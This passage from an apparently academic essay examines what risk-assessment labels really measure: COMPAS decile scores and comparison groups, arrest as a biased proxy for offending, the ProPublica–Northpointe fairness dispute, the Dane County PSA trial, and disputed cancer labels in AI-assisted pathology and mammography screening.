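Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), explains how the software decides that a defendant is "high risk". For violent reoffending, it multiplies five items by weights and adds them up to get a raw score. The items are the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the conditions of supervision, and problems with work and education. Northpointe had already ranked the raw scores of a comparison group and divided them into ten roughly equal parts, or deciles. A defendant whose raw score falls in the lowest decile gets a 1, and one whose score falls in the highest gets a 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

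"High risk" means, roughly, that the defendant's raw score would be in the top 30 per cent of the comparison group. About 30 per cent of that group will be high risk by definition, regardless of how many of them go on to offend.

The manual warns that a low score would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence if the comparison group were unusually violent. It offers eight groups, made up of prisoners and parolees, jail inmates, probationers or a mixture of these, with men and women separate. Each agency chooses its group with Northpointe's guidance, according to the company's list of questions and answers. A draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, examined more than 21,000 of Wisconsin's own assessments to decide which group the state should use in future.

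In the following invented example, a tool perfectly estimates each person's chance of rearrest within two years, and an agency can rank people against either of two groups.

| Decile | Chance of rearrest, ranked against probationers | Chance of rearrest, ranked against prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (low) | 8% | 24% |
| 4 (low) | 14% | 35% |
| 6 (medium) | 23% | 46% |
| 8 (high) | 35% | 60% |
| 10 (high) | 55% | 76% |

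A score of 8 means a 35 per cent chance of reoffending for probationers and a 60 per cent chance for prisoners. A man with the same 35 per cent chance is therefore "high risk" when compared with probationers and "low risk" when compared with prisoners.

Gender raises the same difficulty. The parties in Loomis's case disagreed about how COMPAS used it. According to the manual, the software by default ranks men against men and women against women, which was also the State's account. The Supreme Court accepted that using gender makes the tool more accurate. But because men reoffend more often on average, ranking each sex separately can mean that a "high risk" woman is less likely to reoffend than a "medium risk" man. Anyone who reads the label as a probability is then misled, even though the ranking may be accurate.

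Equal bars on one person's chart can also stand for different chances. Fewer people commit a new violent offence than commit a new offence of any kind, so an 8 for violence will normally mean a smaller chance than an 8 for general reoffending. Other parts of the report use words that sound even more like probabilities, such as the "unlikely", "probable" and "highly probable" that grade people's needs in a sample report from Northpointe. In the manual, "highly probable" for substance abuse begins at decile 5, so it covers about 60 per cent of the comparison group.

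Researchers can convert the ranks into probabilities by tracking how many people at each rank are rearrested. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services did this for COMPAS scores of people on probation. Rearrest rates rose steadily from 9.1 per cent in decile 1 to 64.1 per cent in decile 10. They were 16.9 per cent for people rated low risk, 32.7 per cent for medium risk and 53.8 per cent for high risk. In that population, a person rated "high risk" was slightly more likely than not to be rearrested, so "extremely high risk to re-offend" would greatly overstate the risk.

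Instead of such figures, most validation studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found values between 0.64 and 0.73. Like a decile, the AUC depends only on how people are ranked. If a tool gave everyone twice their true chance of rearrest, its AUC would not change. Calibration, the agreement between predicted chances and actual rates, would reveal the error, but very few studies report it.

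### Reoffending, rearrest and reconviction

A probability of reoffending depends on what counts as reoffending. Northpointe built its general scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Researchers can't observe every crime, so they have to count events that officials recorded. Among the follow-up studies in the manual, those from New York counted arrests, while two large ones from Michigan counted convictions.

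Someone who reoffends is rearrested only if the police learn of the offence and identify a suspect. A reconviction also requires a prosecutor to bring charges and a court to convict. Arrest and conviction records can include innocent people, and they leave out many guilty ones. They may also miss offences committed outside the area they cover. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), which covers the COMPAS scale for predicting misconduct before trial, notes that some felonies in the underlying study could have gone undetected if defendants committed them outside one Michigan county.

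Rearrest therefore stands in for reoffending much as spending stood in for illness in the hospital tool. Researchers have often considered arrests for violent crimes the most reliable version of this proxy, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that view in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in sixteen states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. The share of incidents that led to an arrest varied greatly.

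| Offence | Arrests, White offenders | Arrests, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the racial gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each of these areas, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But about half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders happened in Memphis, compared with 5 per cent of those with White offenders.

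Suppose two men, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 50 per cent chance of committing one assault that the police hear about. At these rates, the Memphis man has a 13 per cent chance of rearrest and the Nashville man has a 27 per cent chance. A perfect forecast of rearrest would rate the Nashville man about twice as risky, though both are equally likely to hurt someone.

These figures do not show that arrest records generally understate offending by Black people. For drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for crimes, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The direction of the error depends on the offence and the place, so no single correction would remove it. The arrest rates for violent crimes are also probably too high, since they leave out unreported crimes. Because so few rapes lead to an arrest, a tool trained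 on arrests may severely underestimate the danger from sex offenders.

In its manual, Northpointe says construct validity is relevant only to the scales that describe people's needs, and it tests the risk scales by how well they predict. That would be enough if "recidivism risk" just meant the chance of a new entry in the records, but a judge who wants to protect the public needs to know the chance of a new crime. A predicate that claims less would be easier to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in forecasts of whether people will miss a court date, which can be measured in a way that doesn't depend on how many police officers a district has.

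### Two meanings of a fair "high risk"

In May 2016, two months before the Wisconsin ruling, the investigative news organisation ProPublica (2016) published *Machine Bias*. It had obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years, which it noted was the developer's own benchmark. The tool wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. It more often mislabelled White defendants as low risk, as the accompanying *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* also reports. ProPublica counted medium as well as high scores as predictions of a new crime, so its "higher risk" category was broader than the manual's "high".

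One defendant, Brisha Borden, scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bike and scooter, and she did not reoffend. That can't show her score was wrong, since almost half of the New York probationers rated high risk weren't rearrested either.

Northpointe and others replied that the scores meant the same for both races. Among people with a given score, similar proportions of Black and White defendants reoffended. The invented figures below, for groups of 1,000 people each, show how both sides could be right.

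| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 360 | 240 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 240 | 160 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 80 | 120 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 320 | 480 |
| Share of high-risk people who were rearrested | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people not rearrested who had been labelled high risk | 43% | 25% |
| Share of rearrested people who had been labelled low risk | 18% | 33% |

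Northpointe considered the "high risk" label fair if the people who received it were equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, and here 60 per cent are in each. ProPublica compared the people who were not rearrested, and those in group A were more likely to have been labelled high risk.

The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who are rearrested, v the share of its high-risk people who are rearrested, and m the share of its rearrested people whom the tool had labelled low risk. The high-risk people who are rearrested then make up p(1 − m) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − v)/v high-risk people who are not rearrested. Dividing by the 1 − p who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate:

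false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For group A this is 0.44/0.56 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.82, or 0.43. If two groups have the same v but different p, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same m unless the label is never wrong. So when the groups' rearrest rates differ, a developer can satisfy Northpointe's standard or ProPublica's, but not both.

Northpointe's standard suits a judge who wants the label to mean the same thing for each defendant, while ProPublica's suits someone who asks which communities the tool's mistakes harm. But both sides measured reoffending by recorded charges or arrests. Fogliato and colleagues point out that if the police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, a tool can meet either standard for rearrest and fail it for reoffending.

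### How people turn the words into numbers

Even a judge who knows the exact probability has to decide whether it is high. Suppose that detaining someone who would have done no harm costs a, and releasing someone who then offends costs b. Detention has the lower expected cost if the chance of an offence, p, satisfies pb > (1 − p)a, or

p > a/(a + b)

A judge who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should detain when the risk of a new crime is above 50 per cent, and one who thinks a new crime is three times as bad as a needless detention should detain above 25 per cent. Both might call their threshold "high risk". COMPAS's cut-off at the eighth decile reflects neither judge's values, because it marks off a fixed share of the comparison group.

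Judges seem to use low thresholds. In a 2003 survey by John Monahan and Eric Silver, judges typically thought a 26 per cent chance of violence was enough to justify committing a psychiatric patient to hospital for a short time. By that standard, "dangerous" includes people who will probably not be violent.

The way a probability is expressed can also affect decisions. In an experiment from 2000, Paul Slovic, Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic clinicians whether to discharge a patient. Among those who read that similar patients had a 20 per cent chance of becoming violent, 21 per cent refused, compared with 41 per cent of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent. Both groups had the same information, but counting patients perhaps made it easier to imagine the violent ones. Printing probabilities on a court report would therefore make "high" less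 ambiguous, but would not ensure that everyone responded to the probability in the same way.

Judges and the tools also differ on who is risky. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail decisions with a machine learning model's forecasts. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. COMPAS's violence scale leaves out the current offence because Northpointe found that it did not help predict general violence.

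The manual gives an example of how far "high risk" can depart from its ordinary meaning. A 51-year-old man has five arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences, but was first arrested at 33 and has always kept to the terms of his supervision. He gets a 3 for violent reoffending. If he were 25 and had been first arrested at 16, he would get an 8. Men may well become less violent with age, as the scores imply. But a judge who reads "high risk of violence" as a judgment of character will misunderstand both scores, and may punish the younger man for his youth, which many courts regard as a reason for leniency.

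### A trial in Dane County

The first randomised trial of a risk score in court also took place in Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, covering age, current charge and criminal history. It scores arrested people from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and of new criminal activity, and flags some for a raised risk of violence. A further set of rules turns the scores and flag into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials in Dane County saw the PSA in a random half of first hearings. They chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a person without payment.

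In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They faced the same problem as lenders, known as selective labels: nobody finds out what people on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The team could count the signature bonds that went to people who then offended. The number of unnecessary demands for bail equals

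(people who would behave well on a signature bond) − (people who received one and behaved well)

Nobody knows how many people would behave well on a signature bond. But random assignment makes their share about the same in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when one compares the judge's errors with and without the PSA.

The scores changed decisions a little. According to an earlier version of the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and about 75 per cent after seeing it. But the judge's error rate did not improve. If the court had simply followed the PSA, it would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The open-source language model Llama 3 also did worse than the judge, though much stronger models have since replaced it.

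*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, confirms the pattern. Among people who scored 5 for new criminal activity, 45 per cent received a signature bond when officials saw the score, compared with 58 per cent when they didn't. So officials took "5" to mean something and acted on it. Yet 28 per cent of people in the PSA half of the trial went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27 per cent in the other half. The PSA also made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

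Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where people scored as high risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those scored as low risk. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would offend or miss court under one decision but not under another. If so, even a perfect forecast could have done little good, because bail does not necessarily lower a high chance of offending.

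### What a readable formula would add

At the Supreme Court's hearing in Loomis's case, the justices repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked, and neither side's lawyers could tell them much. Justice Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding "a significant problem". She also thought the court had made a mistake by refusing to let Northpointe file a brief.

Later research suggested that COMPAS's secret method added little accuracy. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from the Broward County data and asked who would reoffend within two years. Their pooled answers were right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as COMPAS. A model that used only age and number of previous convictions did about as well. Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which four facts about a person's age, gender and arrests worked as well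 as COMPAS.

The comparison with lay people has held up less well than the two-input model. Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely learn. In later studies without such feedback, people did considerably worse. Dressel and Farid's participants also saw only a few relevant facts, whereas a judge has to pick out the relevant facts from police reports, victims' statements and a defendant's manner in court.

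Published weights would have helped Loomis look for errors, as a scorecard helps borrowers. They would also have shown his judge how much of the score came from facts already in the file. The judge had used COMPAS to corroborate a view based largely on Loomis's record, but according to Northpointe's guide, the scores also depend mainly on criminal history. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that either was right. The judge and COMPAS both rated Loomis "high risk", probably for several of the same reasons, but the judge meant Loomis's own chance of committing a crime, while the COMPAS chart showed his rank among other offenders.

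A judge could not have learned of that difference from the weights. A judge could read that youth adds to the score and still not know which group supplied the deciles, whether the label was an arrest or a conviction, or how often people who score an 8 reoffend in Wisconsin. With the PSA, for example, anyone can inspect the rules, and *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) looks for better rules and aims to keep them transparent. Yet it took a trial and years of follow-up to discover how little the PSA's scores for missing court distinguished people in Dane County.

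Most risk scores used in court are still simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine learning system in use for such decisions, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They conclude that the tools have had modest effects at most so far, and report that judges in Virginia paid less attention to one over time. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

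A Dane County memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that all eligible defendants in custody would receive a PSA from January 2020, four years before the final report of the county's results. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard in 2024 that the tool had made no difference, but its *2024 Year in Review* still describes the tool as in use. Officials may use the scores to guide their decisions but do not have to follow them.

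## Cancer: when the diagnosis used for training is itself disputed

Pathologists often disagree about small, early tumours, although cancer seems easier to verify than reoffending. To diagnose cancer, a pathologist examines a biopsy, a sample of tissue from a suspicious mole or breast lump, under a microscope. Developers of cancer-detection software often treat the pathologist's diagnosis as the truth and train their models to reproduce it. But even a diagnosis that all pathologists accept may describe a tumour that would never have harmed the patient.

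### What a label of "cancer" can record

A training label of "cancer" may mean that a pathologist judged the tissue cancerous, or that a doctor diagnosed cancer within some period after the image was taken. Ideally it would mean that the patient had a disease that would cause symptoms or death if untreated, since that is what patients and doctors mostly want to know.

Suppose four women each have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, on the same day.

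| Patient | Pathologist's reading | Diagnosis within two years | Harmful if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has a tiny tumour that will never grow. A radiologist spots it. | Cancer | Cancer | No |
| Birgit has a similar tumour. Nobody ever spots it. | No biopsy | None | No |
| Carin has a faint, growing tumour. Radiologists miss it, and she finds a lump a year later. | No biopsy | Cancer | Yes |
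| Disa has no tumour yet. A fast-growing one appears after six months, and she finds it. | No biopsy | Cancer | Yes |

If developers label images by biopsy result and count women without a biopsy as healthy, they train the model to classify Anna's picture as cancer and Carin's as healthy. The model therefore reproduces the radiologists' oversights as well as the pathologists' standards.

Labels based on later diagnosis correct the mistake about Carin, but they also mark Disa's mammogram as "cancer", although nothing was visible on it. Cases like hers are common. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms found no visible sign of cancer in 82 of them. A model trained on such mammograms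 may learn to pick out women who are likely to develop a tumour as well as women who have one, in which case its "cancer" label would be partly a forecast.

Developers can't collect the ideal label, which is what the tumour would have done if left untreated. Once a surgeon has removed Anna's tumour, nobody can find that out, just as a lender can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

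### Tumours that would never cause harm

In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (2019), the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the screening researcher Gilbert Welch argue that cancer diagnosis has no gold standard, meaning no test that settles whether a patient has the disease. Doctors want to know whether a tumour will go on to cause symptoms and eventually death, but a pathologist sees the tissue at a single moment and judges it by the appearance and arrangement of the cells and some biological markers. In a passage that Healthcare IT News quotes, Adamson and Welch write that "there is no single right answer" to the question of what constitutes cancer.

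Overdiagnosis is the detection of an abnormality that meets the pathological definition of cancer but would never cause symptoms or death. It differs from a false positive, where further tests show that the patient doesn't have cancer. A woman with a false positive may go through frightening weeks and a needle biopsy. An overdiagnosed woman who has surgery may lose a breast for no benefit, and she will probably believe that screening saved her life.

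Nobody can identify an overdiagnosed patient with certainty, so researchers look for overdiagnosis in whole populations. In South Korea, where many people had ultrasound scans of the neck, doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer fifteen times as often in 2011 as in 1993, yet deaths from it hardly changed. Overdiagnosis is less common in breast screening, and estimates of it vary widely. Marc Ryser and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 15 per cent of the cancers found by screening American women every two years are overdiagnosed.

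Adamson and Welch expect machine learning to make the problem worse, because software will find subtler abnormalities and read more tissue at a lower cost. They accept that its diagnoses will be more consistent than human experts', but see no reason to think those diagnoses will be closer to the truth. A model that learns from biopsies can't be expected to separate Anna's tumour from a dangerous one, since both carry the same label. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* adds that software could reduce false positives and still increase overdiagnosis, since an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection in the usual statistics.

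### How often pathologists disagree

A pathologist's reading would be a questionable label even if all pathologists agreed. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, measured how much pathologists agree about melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that can look much like an ordinary mole. The researchers asked 187 pathologists in ten American states to read slides from a collection of 240 skin biopsies and sorted the diagnoses into five classes. Some pathologists read the same slides again at least eight months later.

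| Class | Typical diagnosis | Agreed with an expert panel | Agreed with their own first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, or melanoma in the top layer of skin only | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

When the same pathologist read a biopsy from the middle classes a second time, the diagnosis often changed. Diagnoses are more reliable in everyday practice, because most skin biopsies are plainly benign. Elmore and colleagues estimated that an expert panel would confirm about 83 per cent of all skin biopsy diagnoses made in practice, and would find 8 per cent too serious and 9 per cent not serious enough.

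Experts also disagree among themselves. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight experienced pathologists classified 792 suspicious lesions from German hospitals as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or "other". All eight agreed on 53.5 per cent of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 whose final label was "non-invasive melanoma". One pathologist gave that diagnosis to 4.7 per cent of all the lesions and another to 18.6 per cent.

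The panel overruled the hospitals' diagnoses in 118 cases. In 15 of them, the hospital had diagnosed invasive melanoma and the panel diagnosed a mole. At one hospital, where two pathologists must agree before diagnosing melanoma, the panel disagreed with only 5.7 per cent of diagnoses, compared with 17 to 20 per cent at the other large contributors. That hospital also used extra laboratory tests, so the second pathologist may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

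Haggenmüller and colleagues have released their pictures and labels for other researchers to use. In 72 cases, no diagnosis had a majority, so the most experienced pathologist decided. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven, and decided the label for 34 of the 103 invasive melanomas no more than a millimetre thick. A model trained on these data would learn about thin melanomas partly from one person's diagnostic habits, although its developers might describe the labels as a panel's verdict.

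Diagnostic labels also depend on when they were made. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists reread 20-year-old cases without seeing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions that their predecessors had called abnormal moles. A model trained on the old diagnoses and one trained on the new could each reproduce its labels perfectly and still disagree about every reclassified lesion.

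When pathologists disagree, a model trained on their labels estimates how likely a pathologist is to diagnose a disease, which can differ from how likely the patient is to have it. Suppose that a training set contains many moles that look alike, each labelled by one pathologist, and that 73 per cent of the labels are "melanoma". Both of the penalties that SmartCredit's developers could choose between are lowest when the output equals the proportion of positive labels, so a well-trained network will output 0.73. The app in Cappelen and Dever's dialogue would then display "Malignancy chance = 73%". A patient would take this as the chance that the mole is dangerous, but the network would output 0.73 even if all of these moles were harmless or all of them were deadly.

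In the Miami Herald opinion article *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Adamson and Welch suggest that a diverse panel should read every training biopsy and label it "unanimously cancer", "unanimously not cancer" or "disputed". They think patients with a disputed early cancer have reason to be more hopeful, and that doctors could investigate gentler treatments for them.

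This would stop developers from hiding disagreement inside a "yes" or "no", but the middle category depends on who sits on the panel and how large it is. Suppose that 90 per cent of pathologists would call a certain lesion cancer. A panel of three, chosen at random, would disagree about it with probability 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³, or 27 per cent. For a panel of eight, the probability is 57 per cent. So whether a tumour is "disputed" does not depend only on the tissue. Only long follow-up could show whether disputed tumours are less dangerous.

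### Ink around a mole

A model can also learn something that no pathologist would accept as a sign of cancer. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it, so photographs of melanomas are more likely to include ink. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues used pictures of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas to test whether ink affected a network already on the European market.

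| Pictures | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 3 |

The network detected every melanoma when there was ink in the picture, so anyone who looked only at the melanomas would have thought it was working perfectly. The false alarms show that the ink was part of the reason it classified them as malignant. Dermatologists draw on skin because they already suspect melanoma, so the network's output partly reflected a suspicion that a doctor had formed before taking the photograph.

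Later tests of the same product, Moleanalyzer pro, were more favourable. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology Image Analysis*, Winkler's team tested it on six sets of images covering different kinds of melanoma, and it did well on most but less well on melanomas under the nails and on mucous membranes. In 2023 the team reported a study of 228 suspicious lesions in clinic patients. Dermatologists working alone missed 6 of 38 melanomas and raised false alarms about 53 of 190 moles. After seeing the network's results, they missed no melanomas and raised 31 false alarms. These results support using the network in similar clinics, but they don't show whether ink would still mislead it.

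Whether a shortcut does harm depends on the task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates invasive from non-invasive melanomas. Its developers left pictures with ink in the data. They thought the ink was probably less of a problem for this task, since every lesion in their collection needed removal, but they acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors might be more likely to outline thicker melanomas.

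### A randomised trial in Sweden

Once developers knew about the ink, they knew to crop their pictures, but radiologists can't list every shortcut a network might have learned. They can find out what happens to patients when they use the network. The largest completed test of this kind is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

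In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a commercial neural network called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms. Under the protocol, they were to recall women with the highest 1 per cent of scores for further tests unless the result was obviously a false alarm, but the radiologists always made the final decision.

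*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the standard group. Chance could just barely explain this difference, which became clearer once the data included all participants.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
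| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and no significant rise in false positives.

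The final results, published in 2026, concern interval cancers, which matter because they include the cancers that screening missed and tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial aimed to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading, and its designers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The trial therefore showed that any increase in interval cancers was within this limit, but not that they decreased.

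This is good evidence that radiologists can rely on a network whose internal features they can't read. When the software marked an area, a radiologist could look at the same spot and decide whether it resembled cancer, even if the software had marked it for reasons no radiologist would recognise. Radiologists also relied on low scores, which gave them nothing similar to check. A low score meant that a second radiologist would not look at the picture, and the only justification for that is the trial's overall results.

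In a German study of 463,094 women, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), the software raised 3,959 alerts about mammograms that it rated highly suspicious but a radiologist had judged normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 204 diagnoses of cancer. They rejected almost three-quarters of the alerts, and the study can't fully show how often they were right to do so. The results therefore don't mean that radiologists should always defer to the software.

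MASAI also tested only one product in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists and one type of mammography machine. Even people who hold the evidence-only view have to say what the score is evidence of. The trial used pathologists' diagnoses to decide which tumours counted as cancer.

### Earlier detection or more overdiagnosis

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the interval afterwards. Altogether, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally ill, so the difference of 65 probably consists mostly of undiagnosed tumours in the standard group. Some of these will turn up at a later screening or cause symptoms years from now, while others may never cause harm.

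The reported rise in sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. In the trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338/420, or 80.5 per cent, for the AI group. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless and we left them out, the figure would be 273/355, or 76.9 per cent, and more than half of the improvement would disappear. That is an extreme assumption, but finding harmless tumours does raise sensitivity as the trial defines it.

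The expert panel's position paper argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit and not overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is limited evidence, because although doctors hope to catch dangerous cancers at that stage, a tumour that will never spread would also be small and absent from the lymph nodes. The non-invasive cancers are more informative. The AI group had 23 more of them, about half of which were of the highest grade, and no more of the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48), as one would expect if some of the extra detections had been dangerous.

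The next rounds of screening could help show whether the software merely brought diagnoses forward. If it did, radiologists should later find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, and the difference of 65 should shrink. But if the standard group also gets AI-supported screening by then, the software may find harmless tumours in that group too. The totals would then converge, but this wouldn't show that either group had avoided overdiagnosis.

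Other recent studies mostly measure detection and leave the same question open. In the German study, radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those who didn't found 5.7, but they chose when to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the two radiologists and the AI together did better than the two radiologists alone.

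A second randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, comes closer to measuring harm. It enrolled women whose mammograms looked normal to radiologists but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9 per cent, and gave a random half of them an MRI scan (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, 2024). The scans found about 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, nearly four times as many as in an earlier trial that selected women by breast density. The main outcome is the number of advanced cancers over 27 months, which finding more harmless tumours would not reduce. Advanced cancers here include interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes.

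### A detector that keeps revising its category

Transpara didn't learn from the women in MASAI during the trial, but Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps revising its category after its initial training, until it disagrees with some of the diagnoses it learned from. The detector may be correcting our mistakes, it may have found a medically better category than ours, or its category may have become useless.

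Suppose that 100 moles were originally labeled as melanomas, but the detector now classifies them as benign. A test against the original labels would count 100 errors whether the change was a correction or a dangerous mistake. To find out which it was, a new panel of pathologists could examine the moles without knowing the original labels or the detector's classifications, and researchers could measure how many such moles spread within ten years if nobody removes them. In the invented figures below, 20 out of every 100 undisputed melanomas would spread in that time.

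| What the detector has done | Moles the new panel calls benign | Moles that would spread |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected our mistakes | 90 | 1 |
| Found a better category | 10 | 1 |
| Drifted | 10 | 20 |

If the detector has corrected mistakes, "melanoma" has kept its meaning. In that case, the original pathologists misapplied their own criteria, and a careful panel using those criteria now agrees with the detector. Cappelen and Dever's account of anchoring allows for such scattered errors.

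The case is harder to describe if the detector has learned a better category. The panel still sees melanoma in 90 of the moles, yet almost none of those 90 would spread. If "melanoma" refers to tissue with a certain appearance, the detector is now classifying something else, and its outputs mean something like "will spread". If the word always referred to a dangerous disease, and the appearance was only a sign of it, the detector's outputs are more accurate than the panel's diagnoses. Adamson and Welch's argument suggests that doctors have never had to choose between these meanings. The knowledge principle doesn't clearly favor either one, because a patient would learn more from an output about danger, while a pathologist comparing the case with older records would learn more from one about appearance.

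Doctors have themselves revised a category of cancer in this way. In 2016 an international panel led by Yuri Nikiforov removed the word "carcinoma" from the name of one type of thyroid tumour. It had followed 109 patients whose tumours had not invaded the surrounding tissue, and after at least ten years none had any sign of the disease. All of them had had surgery, so the result showed that they needed no further treatment, but not that the tumours would have been harmless if left alone. The panel announced the change and gave the tumour a new name so that other doctors could tell which definition a report was using, whereas a detector that revised its category by itself would go on displaying the old name.

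Drift could begin with how a hospital uses the detector. If doctors biopsy only the moles it flags, nobody corrects its mistakes about the rest. If its developers then label the rest benign, they train it on its own outputs. It could become more consistent while missing more melanomas. As with the stop sign detector, whether its output still refers to melanoma depends on whether the original labels or the property it tracks fixes the reference, but the hospital should stop using it either way.

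The figures in the last column of the table are the hardest to obtain, because doctors don't leave suspected melanomas in place to see what happens. For some less threatening conditions, researchers can ethically do something similar. In 2024 the American COMET trial reported on 957 women with low-risk abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, who were randomly assigned to surgery or close monitoring. After two years, 5.9 per cent of the surgery group and 4.2 per cent of the monitored group had been diagnosed with invasive cancer. Much longer follow-up of this kind could show which of a detector's "cancers" people can safely leave alone.

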